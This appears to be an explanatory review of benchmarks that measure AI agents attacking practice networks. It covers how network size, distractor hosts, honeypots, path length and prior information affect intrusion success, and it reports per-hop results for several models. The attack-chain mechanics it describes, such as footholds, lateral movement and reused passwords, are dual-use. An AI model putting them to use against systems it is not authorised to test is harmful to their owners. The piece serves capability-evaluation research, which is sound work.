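# Network size, distractor hosts and attack-path length as predictors of AI agent intrusion success

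## What do network size, distractor hosts and path length mean in a test of an AI attacker?

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find the weak points before a criminal does. Specialists have long done this by hand. Researchers and government institutes now also use AI systems as the attacker, partly to make testing cheaper and partly to learn what an AI system could do if misused. They run most of these trials on small practice networks, whereas a company may own thousands of machines. Whether a result from a small network applies to a company's network depends on how the two differ. A bigger network can have more machines that are useless to an attacker, more machines to break into on the way to the goal, or both.

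### The attacker and its practice network

The attacker in such a test is an AI agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model only produces text. The software, called the scaffold, runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output and prompts it for the next command. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack as a loop in which the attacker chooses a task, carries it out, updates its record of what it knows and controls, and then chooses again. Scaffolds differ, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together. Some scaffolds offer little more than a command line. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), the scaffold has a supervising model that hands out work to sub-agents, keeps a task list and notes, and summarises its progress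 so that a run can last for many hours.

The target is usually a cyber range. *Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines this as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications. In AI tests, the range is often a set of containers, which are software compartments that appear as separate computers on the network. Each machine or container the agent can see or reach counts as one host. Evaluators isolate the range from other networks and reset it between runs so that every run starts from the same state.

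A run begins with reconnaissance, in which the agent finds out which hosts respond and what software they run. It then looks for a flaw in an exposed host and uses it to get in. A captured host from which the agent can reach others is called a foothold. It is useful mostly because it can often contact machines that the agent couldn't reach from outside. Capturing more hosts from there is called lateral movement. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a paper on network defence, treats lateral movement as a distinct second phase of an intrusion, in which attackers take over or upgrade login credentials to get from one system to the next. The run ends when the agent reaches its final objective, gives up or runs out of time.

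Real intrusions can follow the same pattern. Singer and colleagues give the example of the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. The intruders entered through two public web servers, found unprotected passwords on one of them, used those passwords to get into the database servers, and took data from 48 databases.

### Seven hosts, three segments, three hops

A small company's network, for example, might have seven hosts in three segments, with firewalls limiting the traffic between segments. The outer segment faces the internet and holds a web server and a mail server. The office segment behind it holds an application server, a file server and a print server. The innermost segment holds a customer database and a log server. The agent starts outside the network, where it can reach only the outer segment, and its task is to copy one record from the customer database. The web server has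 a flaw that lets the agent run commands on it. From there the agent can reach the application server, which also has a flaw, and a password on the application server gives access to the database. The other four hosts have no usable weakness and hold nothing of value.

The network size is seven, counting every host that becomes visible during the test, although the agent sees only two at the start. The attack path is three hops long: web server, application server, database. Each compromise on the way to the objective is a hop, including that of the entry host. Gaining administrator rights on a host the agent already controls takes extra work but doesn't count as a hop. The mail, file, print and log servers are distractor hosts because they aren't part of any intended attack path. Papers also call such hosts benign, background or decoy hosts. "Decoy" can mislead, because in security it often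 means a trap that raises an alarm, whereas a distractor may be an ordinary device such as a printer.

When there is a single path and each hop reaches a new host, the network size (N) is the path length (L) plus the number of distractors (D). In this example, N = L + D gives 7 = 3 + 4. An experimenter can therefore set only two of the three freely. Adding distractors enlarges the network by the same number, and lengthening the path in a network of fixed size leaves fewer distractors. A comparison of a small network with a large one is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the path length, the number of distractors or both changed.

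Path length and network size can change independently. If the company adds 93 laptops without weaknesses, the network has 100 hosts but the path still has three hops. If it instead rearranges the original seven hosts in a line, each reachable only from the one before, the path to the last host has seven hops and there are no distractors.

Existing benchmarks vary in the same way. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has eight ranges. Two of them have 18 hosts each, with three hosts on the attack chain in one and six in the other. The smallest range has 15 hosts, five of them on the chain. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the path fixed at three hops and varied only the background hosts, which took its networks from about 7 visible hosts to about 50. MHBench (Singer and colleagues) includes an Equifax-inspired network with 48 databases to steal from. No MHBench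 network has more than 50 hosts, so nearly every host in that one is a target rather than a distractor.

### Paths, information and budget

Other properties of a test change, or seem to change, with its size, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of another.

Networks also differ in the number of possible paths. Suppose the mail server in the example also had a flaw and could reach the application server. The network would still have seven hosts and the attack would still take three hops, but the agent could start in either of two places, and the mail server would no longer be a distractor. Extra machines in a real company may well add flaws and therefore paths, whereas distractors in a benchmark are designed to add none. Designers cannot be quite sure that they add none, and published path lengths are those of the intended paths. Jiang and colleagues accept a range only after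 an agent has completed the intended attack on it, but they note that this does not exclude other valid routes.

The information level, meaning how much the agent is told before it starts, can also affect how hard a network is to search. In black-box tests, penetration testers know nothing about the target's interior, while in white-box tests they have source code and design documents. *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a survey of AI penetration testing by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), places grey-box tests, which give partial knowledge, between the two. Benchmarks use finer scales. At the lowest level of Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, RangeBench, the agent receives an entry address and an objective. The next level adds the network layout, and the highest adds the target services, the known flaw on each target and any passwords required. No level includes ready-made attack code. Liu and colleagues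 use a similar scale, which starts with the entry address alone, then adds the layout, then specific flaws and hints such as where to find a leaked password. At the top of either scale, the agent effectively has a list of the hosts that matter, so fifty hosts at that level may be easier to search than twelve with only an entry address.

A test also sets a budget, which limits the agent's turns, tokens or time. A token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and a turn is one round of the loop between model and scaffold. RangeBench runs stop after 300 turns or one hour, while Singer and colleagues allow 75 minutes. Inspecting a useless host uses turns, and so does each further hop, so a larger network under the same budget leaves less effort for each host. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn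 that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget. They recommend reporting scores as a function of the computing effort allowed, because otherwise an evaluator cannot tell whether an agent was lost or just needed more time.

### How evaluators score a run

Suppose an agent makes ten runs on the seven-host network. Eight runs capture the web server, six of those go on to the application server, and three of those reach the database. The end-to-end success, the share of runs that reach the final objective, is 30%. The continuation rate is the share of runs completing an earlier hop that also complete a later one. It is 6/8 from the first hop to the second and 3/6 from the second to the third. Multiplying the first-hop success rate by these two continuation rates gives the end-to-end success: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30. Reporting the rate for each hop distinguishes an agent that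 cannot get in from one that gets in but fails to go further.

Partial-progress scores give credit for unfinished attacks. Jiang and colleagues use chain progress, which is the deepest hop a run completed divided by the length of the path, averaged over all runs. In the example, three runs score 1, three score 2/3, two score 1/3 and two score 0, which averages to 57%, whereas counting only complete attacks gives 30%. The UK AI Security Institute reports results for one range both ways in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, as complete attacks out of ten attempts and as the average number of steps completed out of 32. Liu and colleagues instead count captured hosts, which they verify by checking for a marker file that the agent must leave on each.

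It also matters whether the agent must reach a named target or may take any of several. RangeBench requires one particular final objective. In MHBench, a network counts as a success if the agent obtains at least one critical asset (a key host or a sensitive dataset) in at least one of five trials. This is much easier to achieve, particularly when a network has 48 such assets. Singer and colleagues therefore also report how many of the five trials yielded at least one critical asset, and what share of all the critical assets the agent obtained across the trials.

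The five trials can be scored in more than one way. Peng and colleagues define pass@k as the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an agent with a 30% chance per attempt reaches about 66% for best of three and 83% for best of five. Liu and colleagues use the label "Pass@3" for two different measures. Their "Pass@3 (Avg.)" is the mean over three attempts, which estimates the success rate of a single attempt, while their "Pass@3 (Max)" counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts solved it. Best-of-several may be the fairer measure of an attacker who can try again, though defenders of a real network might notice the first attempt.

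### Why a step is not a hop

The 32 steps in AISI's score come from The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a corporate network from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The steps are milestones, and the first ones come before the agent has captured anything. A single hop can include several steps, such as finding a service, identifying its flaw, running a first command and gaining administrator rights.

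Liu and colleagues use "step" for a much smaller unit, one execution step of the agent, and allow 500 of them in each multi-host run. Singer and colleagues count tasks, where a task is a sequence of commands that brings the attack to a new state, such as access to another server; their networks require between 5 and 104 tasks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scoring scheme for cyber operations, defines a step as a focused task on a single problem in one area of security, without reference to hosts. "Depth" is ambiguous too, since Liu and colleagues also use it for the number of interactions needed to reach a flawed page inside one web application. One successful attack on the seven-host network could be counted as three hops, a dozen milestones or 150 agent actions. A decline in success per step in one benchmark therefore can't be directly converted into a decline per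 hop in another.

### How large the test networks are

Test networks run from a single host to several thousand, with most of the purpose-built ones near the lower end.

| Test | Hosts | Intended attack path | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-host tasks | 1 | 1 hop | Peng and colleagues |
| RangeBench | about 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible | 3 hops | Jiang and colleagues |
| AgentCyberRange | 15 to 23 per range | 3 to 6 hosts on the chain | Liu and colleagues |
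| MHBench | 22 to 50 per network | 5 to 104 tasks | Singer and colleagues |
| Live university network | about 8,000 | none set | Lin and colleagues |

Unlike the other networks, the university network is a working computer science network, and nobody built an attack path into it. It has 12 subnets, seven open to the public internet and five accessible only through a private connection. Path length and distractor count have exact values only when a designer knows the attack path in advance, so no one can say how many of the 8,000 hosts are distractors. The test also has no final objective. Lin and colleagues award points for each vulnerability according to its technical difficulty and severity, so the score is not an end-to-end success rate.

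Even 8,000 hosts is not especially large for an organisation. *SENTINEL-RL* describes a widely used record of 58 days of traffic at Los Alamos National Laboratory that covers 17,684 endpoints. That is more than 350 times the number of hosts in MHBench's largest network.

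## What happened when path length and network size were varied separately?

Jiang and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on path length and network size with RangeFactory, a system they published in August 2026 that builds cyber ranges automatically. They used it to create the 287 attack chains of RangeBench and placed each chain in networks of four sizes, from about 7 to about 50 visible hosts, for a total of 1,148 ranges. The four versions of a chain differ only in their background hosts.

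About four hosts lie off the attack path in the smallest network and about 47 in the largest. Every chain has three hops, but each target host holds a hidden objective, so a single run shows how many hops the agent completed. This allows the effect of size to be measured across the four networks and the effect of depth across successive hops within the same runs.

### How RangeFactory builds a chain

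RangeFactory starts from 257 small software environments, each with one vulnerability from CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. An AI agent attacks each environment on its own, using published material on how to reproduce the flaw. If the attack works, a second agent tests what an intruder could do from there, such as running commands, reading files, contacting other parts of the network or obtaining a password. RangeFactory relies only on abilities that a test has confirmed, so it doesn't count a flaw that lets an attacker read files as one that also lets the attacker run commands. For each environment that passes, it stores what the attack requires, what it yields and a guide to carrying it out. Jiang and colleagues call this package an Atom, and they obtained 239 of them. The other 18 environments lacked necessary files or didn't reproduce the flaw reliably.

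A template then supplies the network's segments, the rules for traffic between them, and three empty slots in a row. RangeFactory fills the slots in order and accepts an Atom only if the attacker would by then have everything the Atom requires. For instance, if the second host accepts connections only from inside the network, the first hop must give the attacker a position inside. Of 23,789 proposals, some only partly filled in, 1,840 passed these checks as candidate ranges.

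Jiang and colleagues tested whether such careful matching was necessary by assembling ranges in four ways, with 200 proposals each. When they combined vulnerabilities at random, 88.5% of the ranges started up correctly, but an agent could complete the attack in only 4.0%. Matching by catalogue descriptions raised the share with a completable attack to 13.5%, matching by confirmed abilities to 43.5%, and the full procedure to 60.0%. Because a network can run without containing a workable attack path, a benchmark that checked only whether its networks ran would count impossible attacks as agent failures.

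### Which chains survive validation

An AI agent must therefore also complete the full attack on each candidate range before the range enters the benchmark. The agent at this stage is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It receives the attack guides and the usual RangeBench budget of 300 turns and one hour. A separate program checks that it reached the hidden objectives in the right order. After a failure, RangeFactory can diagnose the cause and let the agent try again. Of 200 candidates that Jiang and colleagues examined closely, 190 started up correctly. The agent completed the attack on 89 of those at the first attempt and on 31 more after a diagnosis, so 120 passed.

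Of the 460 chains considered for the benchmark, 287 (62.4%) passed validation. This selects for chains that a current AI model can finish within an hour if it knows how. The rejected chains probably include some that were difficult but possible, as well as impossible ones. To find out how many were workable, Jiang and colleagues gave 150 rejected ranges to another model, Kimi-K3, under the same conditions. It completed 12, or 8.0% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 13.5%). At that rate, about 55 of all 692 rejected ranges would be workable. Adding those to the benchmark would lower Kimi-K3's overall success rate only from 55.7% to about 53%, even if it failed on every one of them without a guide. The number of wrongly rejected ranges could be higher, since Kimi-K3 may also have failed on some workable ones.

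Validation may also have made network size look less harmful than it is. The chains come in complete sets of four both before and after validation, so a chain apparently had to pass in all four networks to be kept. If the guided agent completed a chain in the 7-host network but failed in the 50-host one, validation would have removed the whole set, including a clear case of size making a difference. This effect is probably small, because a guided agent has little reason to explore background hosts.

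### The models and the rules

Jiang and colleagues tested Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai respectively, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. None was the strongest model of its time. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) placed Kimi-K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient model in a family whose flagship is Sol, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges.

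Each model attacked each range once under each condition, with the same budget but without the guides. The results for depth and size come from the highest information level, at which the agent already knows its targets and their flaws but still has to work out how to exploit those flaws and get from one target to the next. Jiang and colleagues reran attacks that failed because of a technical fault in the range, but they counted refusals, early stops and exhausted budgets as failures.

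### Success at each hop

Kimi-K3 reached the first objective in 73.8% of its runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. For the other models, the second success rate can be calculated from chain progress, which on a three-hop path equals the average of the three success rates. GLM-5.2's chain progress is 51.2%, so its three rates add up to 153.6. Subtracting 62.8 for the first hop and 41.2 for the third gives a second-hop rate of 49.6%. Because the published figures are rounded, rates calculated this way may be off by about a quarter of a percentage point.

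| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Continuation, hop 1 to 2 | Continuation, hop 2 to 3 | Continuation, hop 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 87% | 87% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 49.6% | 41.2% | 79% | 83% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 44.6% | 36.2% | 77% | 81% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.5% | 70% | 76% | 53.0% |

Among runs that gained a foothold, between 24.5% (Kimi-K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) failed at a later hop. A test that ended at the first compromised host would miss these failures, and Luna's measured success rate would be almost twice its rate for the full attack.

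Even so, more runs failed at the first hop than at the other two combined. Kimi-K3 had 59% of its failures there, and Luna had 73%. The third hop was no harder to complete than the second. Kimi-K3's continuation rate was the same at both, and the other three models did slightly better at the third. Success declined over this short path, with no sign of a sudden collapse.

Success rates fell much less steeply over three hops than they would have if every hop had the same, independent chance of success as the first. Under that assumption, Kimi-K3, with a 73.8% chance at each hop, would complete all three in 40% of runs, and Luna would do so in 9%. The actual figures are 55.7% and 23.5%. One likely reason is that the first hop filters the runs. Those that get past it tend to involve flaws the model handles well, and the model has evidently agreed to carry out the attack.

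Refusals may matter most for Luna. OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests and also monitors its use in real time to restrict users outside its trusted-access programme from developing chained exploits. If Jiang and colleagues ran Luna without that access, these restrictions may explain some of its failures. Luna also used a median of 86 tool calls (commands or other actions through the scaffold) and 27 minutes per run, whereas the other models used 138 to 152 calls and 45 to 49 minutes. Jiang and colleagues link its low success to stopping earlier and exploring less. In their own benchmark, Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 declined to attack, so refusals lower a model's score less there than on RangeBench.

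Because the three success rates come from the same runs, a more difficult initial break-in can't explain the lower success at later hops. The later flaws may be harder to exploit, the agent may have lost track of its earlier findings, or it may have spent too much of its hour on the first host. Jiang and colleagues note that separating the first two causes would require runs that start with a foothold already in place, which they didn't include. They also didn't test chains that branched or had more than three hops.

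### Success as the network grows

All four models did worse with every increase in network size. The calls and minutes in the table are medians, and the last column is the change from the smallest network to the largest.

| Model | Measure | About 7 hosts | About 12 | About 31 | About 50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Success | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | −10.6 points |
| | Tool calls | 104 | 125 | 151 | 177 | +70% |
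| | Minutes | 33.2 | 40.1 | 48.4 | 56.7 | +71% |
| GLM-5.2 | Success | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | −10.1 points |
| | Tool calls | 110 | 133 | 159 | 189 | +72% |
| | Minutes | 34.4 | 42.2 | 50.6 | 60.0 | +74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Success | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | −10.3 points |
| | Tool calls | 114 | 139 | 168 | 198 | +74% |
| | Minutes | 35.7 | 44.2 | 53.5 | 63.7 | +78% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Success | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | −9.8 points |
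| | Tool calls | 70 | 80 | 94 | 106 | +51% |
| | Minutes | 19.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 35.0 | +84% |

The fall of about ten points is modest for a network seven times as large. Effort rose much more, with tool calls up 51% to 74% and time up 71% to 84%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the extra effort to exploring background hosts. But the medians include failed runs, so if failed runs last longer than successful ones, the additional failures may explain some of the increase.

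The four models lost almost the same number of points, but the weaker ones lost a larger share of their successes. Kimi-K3 lost 10.6 of its 60.8 points, or about 17% of its successes, while GLM-5.2 lost 22%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 25% and GPT-5.6-Luna 34%. The point losses suggest that bigger networks affect all models equally, whereas the proportional losses suggest that stronger models cope much better. Both interpretations fit the data between 7 and 50 hosts, but they lead to different predictions for larger networks.

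The first few distractor hosts did more harm per host than the later ones. The models lost 3.2 to 3.5 points when the network grew from 7 to 12 hosts, and 3.3 to 3.5 points when it grew from 12 to 31, although the second increase added almost four times as many hosts. They lost another 3.3 to 3.7 points with the last increase, which was again about 19 hosts.

### Could the fall be chance?

With only one run per model and range, luck can affect the comparison. The four versions of a chain also share the same weaknesses, so Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains as the independent observations instead of the 1,148 ranges. They then calculate a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a mathematical limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. It requires no assumption about how the results are distributed, only that they lie within a known range. For G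 chains with scores between 0 and 1, the 95% margin is

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2G),

which is 8.0 percentage points when G is 287. The difference between two networks can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so the margin doubles to 16.0 points. Kimi-K3's fall of 10.6 points then becomes an interval that stretches from a fall of 26.6 to a rise of 5.4. The intervals for the other three models also include zero.

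By this standard, the experiment doesn't establish that network size has any effect on success. But the standard is very strict, because it allows for almost every chain flipping between success and failure when the background hosts change. It can't even distinguish Kimi-K3 from GLM-5.2, whose overall success rates differ by 14.5 points.

The usual formula for comparing two success rates gives a more precise estimate. If p is the success rate and N the number of runs, the standard error of each rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Kimi-K3's rates were 60.8% and 50.2%, with 287 runs each, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the difference and a 95% margin of about 8.1 points. The fall would then lie between 2.5 and 18.7 points. The same calculation gives margins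 of 7 to 8 points for the other models, and none of their intervals includes zero.

Even this formula probably overstates the uncertainty, because it ignores that the same chains appear in both networks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models that had answered the same questions. For many tests, the variance of the difference between two models was about the same as the variance of one model's score, rather than twice as large. Here, one model attacks the same chains in two networks, so Wang's result may not apply. If it does, the margin shrinks to between 5 and 6 points, well below the observed fall of about ten points. A real decline is therefore likely, but it could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times as large as the table suggests.

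These calculations take the published success rates at face value, but the rates have some oddities. Ten of the sixteen don't correspond to a whole number of successes in 287 runs. A rate of 60.8%, for example, would require 174.5 successes. The benchmark has equally many ranges of each size, so a model's four rates should also average out to its overall score. Luna's average is 24.1% against an overall score of 23.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 35.8% against 36.2%, which is more than rounding can explain. The decline is also surprisingly even. Each of the twelve steps down is roughly ten ranges out of 287, give or take one, although chance alone would typically move the count by about three. Missing runs could explain the first two oddities, and some form of smoothing could explain all three. The mismatches are small compared with a fall of ten points, but they are a reason not to read much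 into the exact shape of the decline.

The evidence for an effect of depth is stronger. A run can't complete the third hop without completing the first, so the difference between the two completion rates can't be negative, and the narrower Hoeffding margin of 8 points applies. For the four models, the completion rate was 18.1 to 21.6 points lower at the third hop than at the first. Even under the worst-case method, the true drop is at least 10 points for every model.

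### The one-hour limit

Larger networks may have lowered success partly because the agents ran out of time. Each run was limited to one hour, though recorded times can be slightly longer because they include delays in the connection to the model and in the surrounding software. In the networks with about 50 hosts, the median run took 56.7 minutes for Kimi-K3, 60.0 for GLM-5.2 and 63.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so about half the runs of the latter two models used all the time allowed. In the smallest networks, the median run took 33 to 36 minutes for all three models, which left plenty of time to recover from mistakes.

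The limit of 300 turns probably mattered less. Dividing the median times by the median numbers of calls suggests that these three models took about 19 seconds per call. At that rate, an agent making one call per turn would reach the one-hour limit after about 190 turns.

If the one-hour limit cut off attacks that were still making progress, a longer limit would reduce the measured effect of size. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* supports this possibility. On two other ranges, performance kept rising as models received more compute. Multiplying the budget by the same factor added a similar amount each time, and AISI saw no plateau. RangeBench used only one budget, so its results can't show how many failures in large networks were due to the time limit.

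GPT-5.6-Luna's results are evidence that time wasn't the only problem. Its median run in the largest networks took 35 minutes, well within the limit, yet its success rate fell by about as many points as the other models' rates, and it lost the largest share of its successes. Many of its failed runs must have ended early because the model refused, gave up or wrongly concluded that it had finished. Extra time wouldn't help those runs unless Luna also became more persistent.

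### The effect of knowing the targets

How much the agents knew beforehand mattered far more than network size. Jiang and colleagues ran all four models at three information levels and averaged the results over the four network sizes.

| Model | Entry address and objective only | Plus network layout | Plus target services, flaws and passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
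| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The layout alone added only 2 to 5 points, and details of the targets added another 17 to 36. From the lowest level to the highest, success rose by a factor of 3.6 for Kimi-K3 and 5.2 for Luna. Even the smallest of the four gains, Luna's 19.0 points, exceeds the 16-point Hoeffding margin, which the size result does not.

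In the Kimi-K3 attacks that Jiang and colleagues published after removing faulty and duplicate records, missing information hurt the agent more after it captured the first target than before. With only the entry address, Kimi-K3 captured the first target in 46% of runs, and a third of those runs went on to complete the chain. With full information, it captured the first target in 74% of runs, and three-quarters of those completed the chain. A plausible explanation is that even the least informed agent knows the entry address but has to find the second and third targets itself. It may also have spent more of its hour getting in.

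At the highest level, however, the agent no longer has to find the right hosts, identify their flaws or look for passwords, and the results don't show how much each kind of help contributes. Because the flaws come from a public catalogue, naming one may also help a model retrieve details from its training data. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the result as the combined effect of all this help.

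Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on their own ranges. Several agents benefited little from the layout and still had to work out how to reach the hosts and link the steps. Pointing out specific flaws and giving hints helped more clearly, raising the success of the best model, GPT-5.5, from 31.7% to 46.3%. That gain is smaller than any on RangeBench, but the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable because Liu and colleagues counted captured hosts instead of finished chains and allowed two hours per run.

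The published size comparison covers only the highest information level, which limits what it can show about a real intrusion. An agent that knows its targets can ignore most of the other hosts, yet its success rate still fell by about ten points on networks with a few dozen more of them. An intruder without that knowledge would have to inspect many of those hosts to find the useful ones, so it could lose a larger share of its successes. The drop in points might still be smaller, because Kimi-K3 succeeded in only 15.4% of runs when it had nothing but the entry address. Jiang and colleagues ran the lower information levels on networks of all four sizes, so they could check this by breaking down those results by network size.

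## How do irrelevant machines and services mislead an agent?

In the RangeBench size comparison, the agents knew their targets. An agent that has to find its targets uses up turns on harmless hosts, scanning them, identifying their software and trying attacks that can't work. The output takes up space in the model's context, the limited amount of text that it can consider at once. The agent also has to decide when to give up on a host. No scan proves that a host has no weakness, so a failed attempt may mean that the host is harmless, that the agent chose the wrong attack, or that it chose the right attack but made a mistake carrying it out.

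Published tests contain three kinds of distraction:

- Extra hosts enlarge the network, and the agent may be able to reach some of them only after capturing others.
- Extra services are harmless programs, such as a blog or a database, that run on the same host as a vulnerable one. They leave the network size unchanged but give the agent more to examine.
- Honeypots look vulnerable and raise an alarm when someone uses them, so they can cost an attacker its access as well as its time.

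### When to give up on a host

Suppose an agent has 300 turns and needs 60 of them to break into the only vulnerable host on a network. It tries the hosts in random order and gives up on a harmless one after ten turns. With four harmless hosts, it always reaches the vulnerable one in time. With 47, about as many as in the largest RangeBench networks, it has time to try only 24 of them first, so it succeeds only if the vulnerable host is among the first 25 of the 48 in its order, a 52% chance.

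If the agent gave up on each host after five turns, it could examine all 47 harmless hosts and still have 60 turns left. But five turns might be too few to notice the weakness. If the agent missed it 30% of the time, its success rate would be 70% on both networks, up from 52% on the large one and down from 100% on the small one. The best time to give up therefore depends on the number of hosts, and an agent that does well on small networks may spend too long on each host in large ones. Checking the hosts in a better order would also help. If a quick first scan reliably placed the vulnerable host in the more promising half, the agent could spend ten turns on each harmless host and still succeed every time.

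*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money an agent spent on honeypots. The agent ran on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, and had a budget of between $1 and $5 for model use. It faced 20 hosts, 12 of them vulnerable machines and eight of them honeypots. Without a rule for leaving, it spent an average of $0.50 on each honeypot it entered. A simple stopping rule lowered that only to $0.44, while a check for recognising honeypots after entry lowered it to $0.04.

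Ordinary machines without known flaws cost far less than convincing decoys. Xie and colleagues put the cost of scanning one at $0.002 to $0.003, so a thousand would add $2 to $3. By these figures, one convincing decoy costs about as much as 200 plainly harmless machines. This assumes that an agent can dismiss a machine after a scan, which may not be true of a fully patched service that resembles a vulnerable one.

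Xie and colleagues also compared ways of dividing the $5. Choosing hosts at random captured an average of 2.33 real hosts, and splitting the money equally captured 3.00. A third policy, which ranked hosts by promise and lowered the rank of any host it had already spent money on, captured 3.66. With three runs per policy, the gap between the last two is only 11 captures against nine. But when they removed the penalty for money already spent, the average fell to 0.33, or one capture in three runs, which is hard to attribute to chance. Without that penalty, an agent can spend its whole budget on one host.

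This agent could capture at most four of the 12 real hosts. The other eight had genuine weaknesses that it couldn't exploit, so they were distractions too. The agent may have spent more on them than on the honeypots, which accounted for only about $0.20 of the $5 under each of the three policies.

### Harmless services beside a vulnerable one

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) varied the number of extra services on a host. Its benchmark, TermiBench, has 510 hosts. Each host runs one service with a publicly known flaw, plus zero, one, three, five or seven harmless services chosen at random from 14 common applications. The agent starts with only a range of network addresses and succeeds if it obtains a shell (a command line) on the host.

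The tests covered 230 of the hosts: all 30 without harmless services and a random 50 from each of the other levels. The agent had five attempts at each host, and the host counted as a success if any attempt worked. Mai and colleagues ran four models in their own scaffold, TermiAgent, and in two older ones, VulnBot and PentestGPT. PentestGPT obtained no shells.

| Scaffold and model | No harmless services | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
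|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, GPT-5 | 30% | 42% | 42% | 34% | 46% |
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 62% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 40% | 40% | 42% | 58% | 72% |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-8B | 47% | 52% | 34% | 60% | 48% |
| VulnBot, four models combined | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the TermiAgent results, success does not fall steadily as harmless services are added to a host. DeepSeek-V3 did worse on the hosts with the most harmless services, while Qwen3-30B did much better. The counts for Qwen3-8B add up to 111 hosts, but the published total is 131, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. For the other three models combined, the success rate was 42% with no harmless services, 48% with one, three or five, and 55% with seven.

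Harmless services are unlikely to help an attacker. Each level is a separate random sample, so some samples may contain easier flaws than others, and with 50 hosts a success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Any shell counts as a success, however the agent gets it, so a badly configured "harmless" service would raise the count. Scoring the best of five attempts can also hide a decline. If an agent's chance of success per attempt on a host fell from 60% to 40%, its chance of at least one success in five attempts would fall only from 99% to 92%.

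VulnBot's results do point to a decline in success as the number of harmless services grows. It succeeded on 4.0% of hosts with up to three such services and on 1.5% of those with five or seven. But these rates are based on only 21 and six successes, and VulnBot failed on 97% of hosts overall, so it has problems other than harmless services.

The difference between the scaffolds may come partly from how they handle notes. TermiAgent keeps its findings about each service in a separate branch of a tree and gives the model only the branch it is working on. When Mai and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the whole tree, it broke into 39 hosts rather than 118. They point out that the largest loss, nearly 20 hosts, was on machines with seven harmless services. But those machines also had the most successes to lose. Successes fell by about 55% there and by about 72% on all other machines, so the separate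 branches seem to reduce context overload in general, not only the clutter from harmless services.

Withholding information did more measurable harm to agents' performance than adding services. On 33 tasks from an older benchmark, Mai and colleagues withheld hints about the entry point and the route. TermiAgent with DeepSeek-V3 then solved 8 tasks instead of 15, and VulnBot with the same model solved 3 instead of 9.

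### Several real targets at once

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) is a common source for the claim that harmless hosts cause agents to fail. It has 17 tasks with a single vulnerable host and seven "blended" tasks, in which the agent faces several services without knowing how many are vulnerable. Another five tasks are "chained", meaning the agent can reach some hosts only through others. The agent has 80 steps for a single-host task and 150 for any other, and it gets five attempts. The seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores describe that generation.

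| Model | Single host | Blended | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 26% | 32% as printed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chained score for GPT-5-mini is probably a misprint, because the model's published total implies about 12%. No model solved any of three other tasks in which a firewall protected the target.

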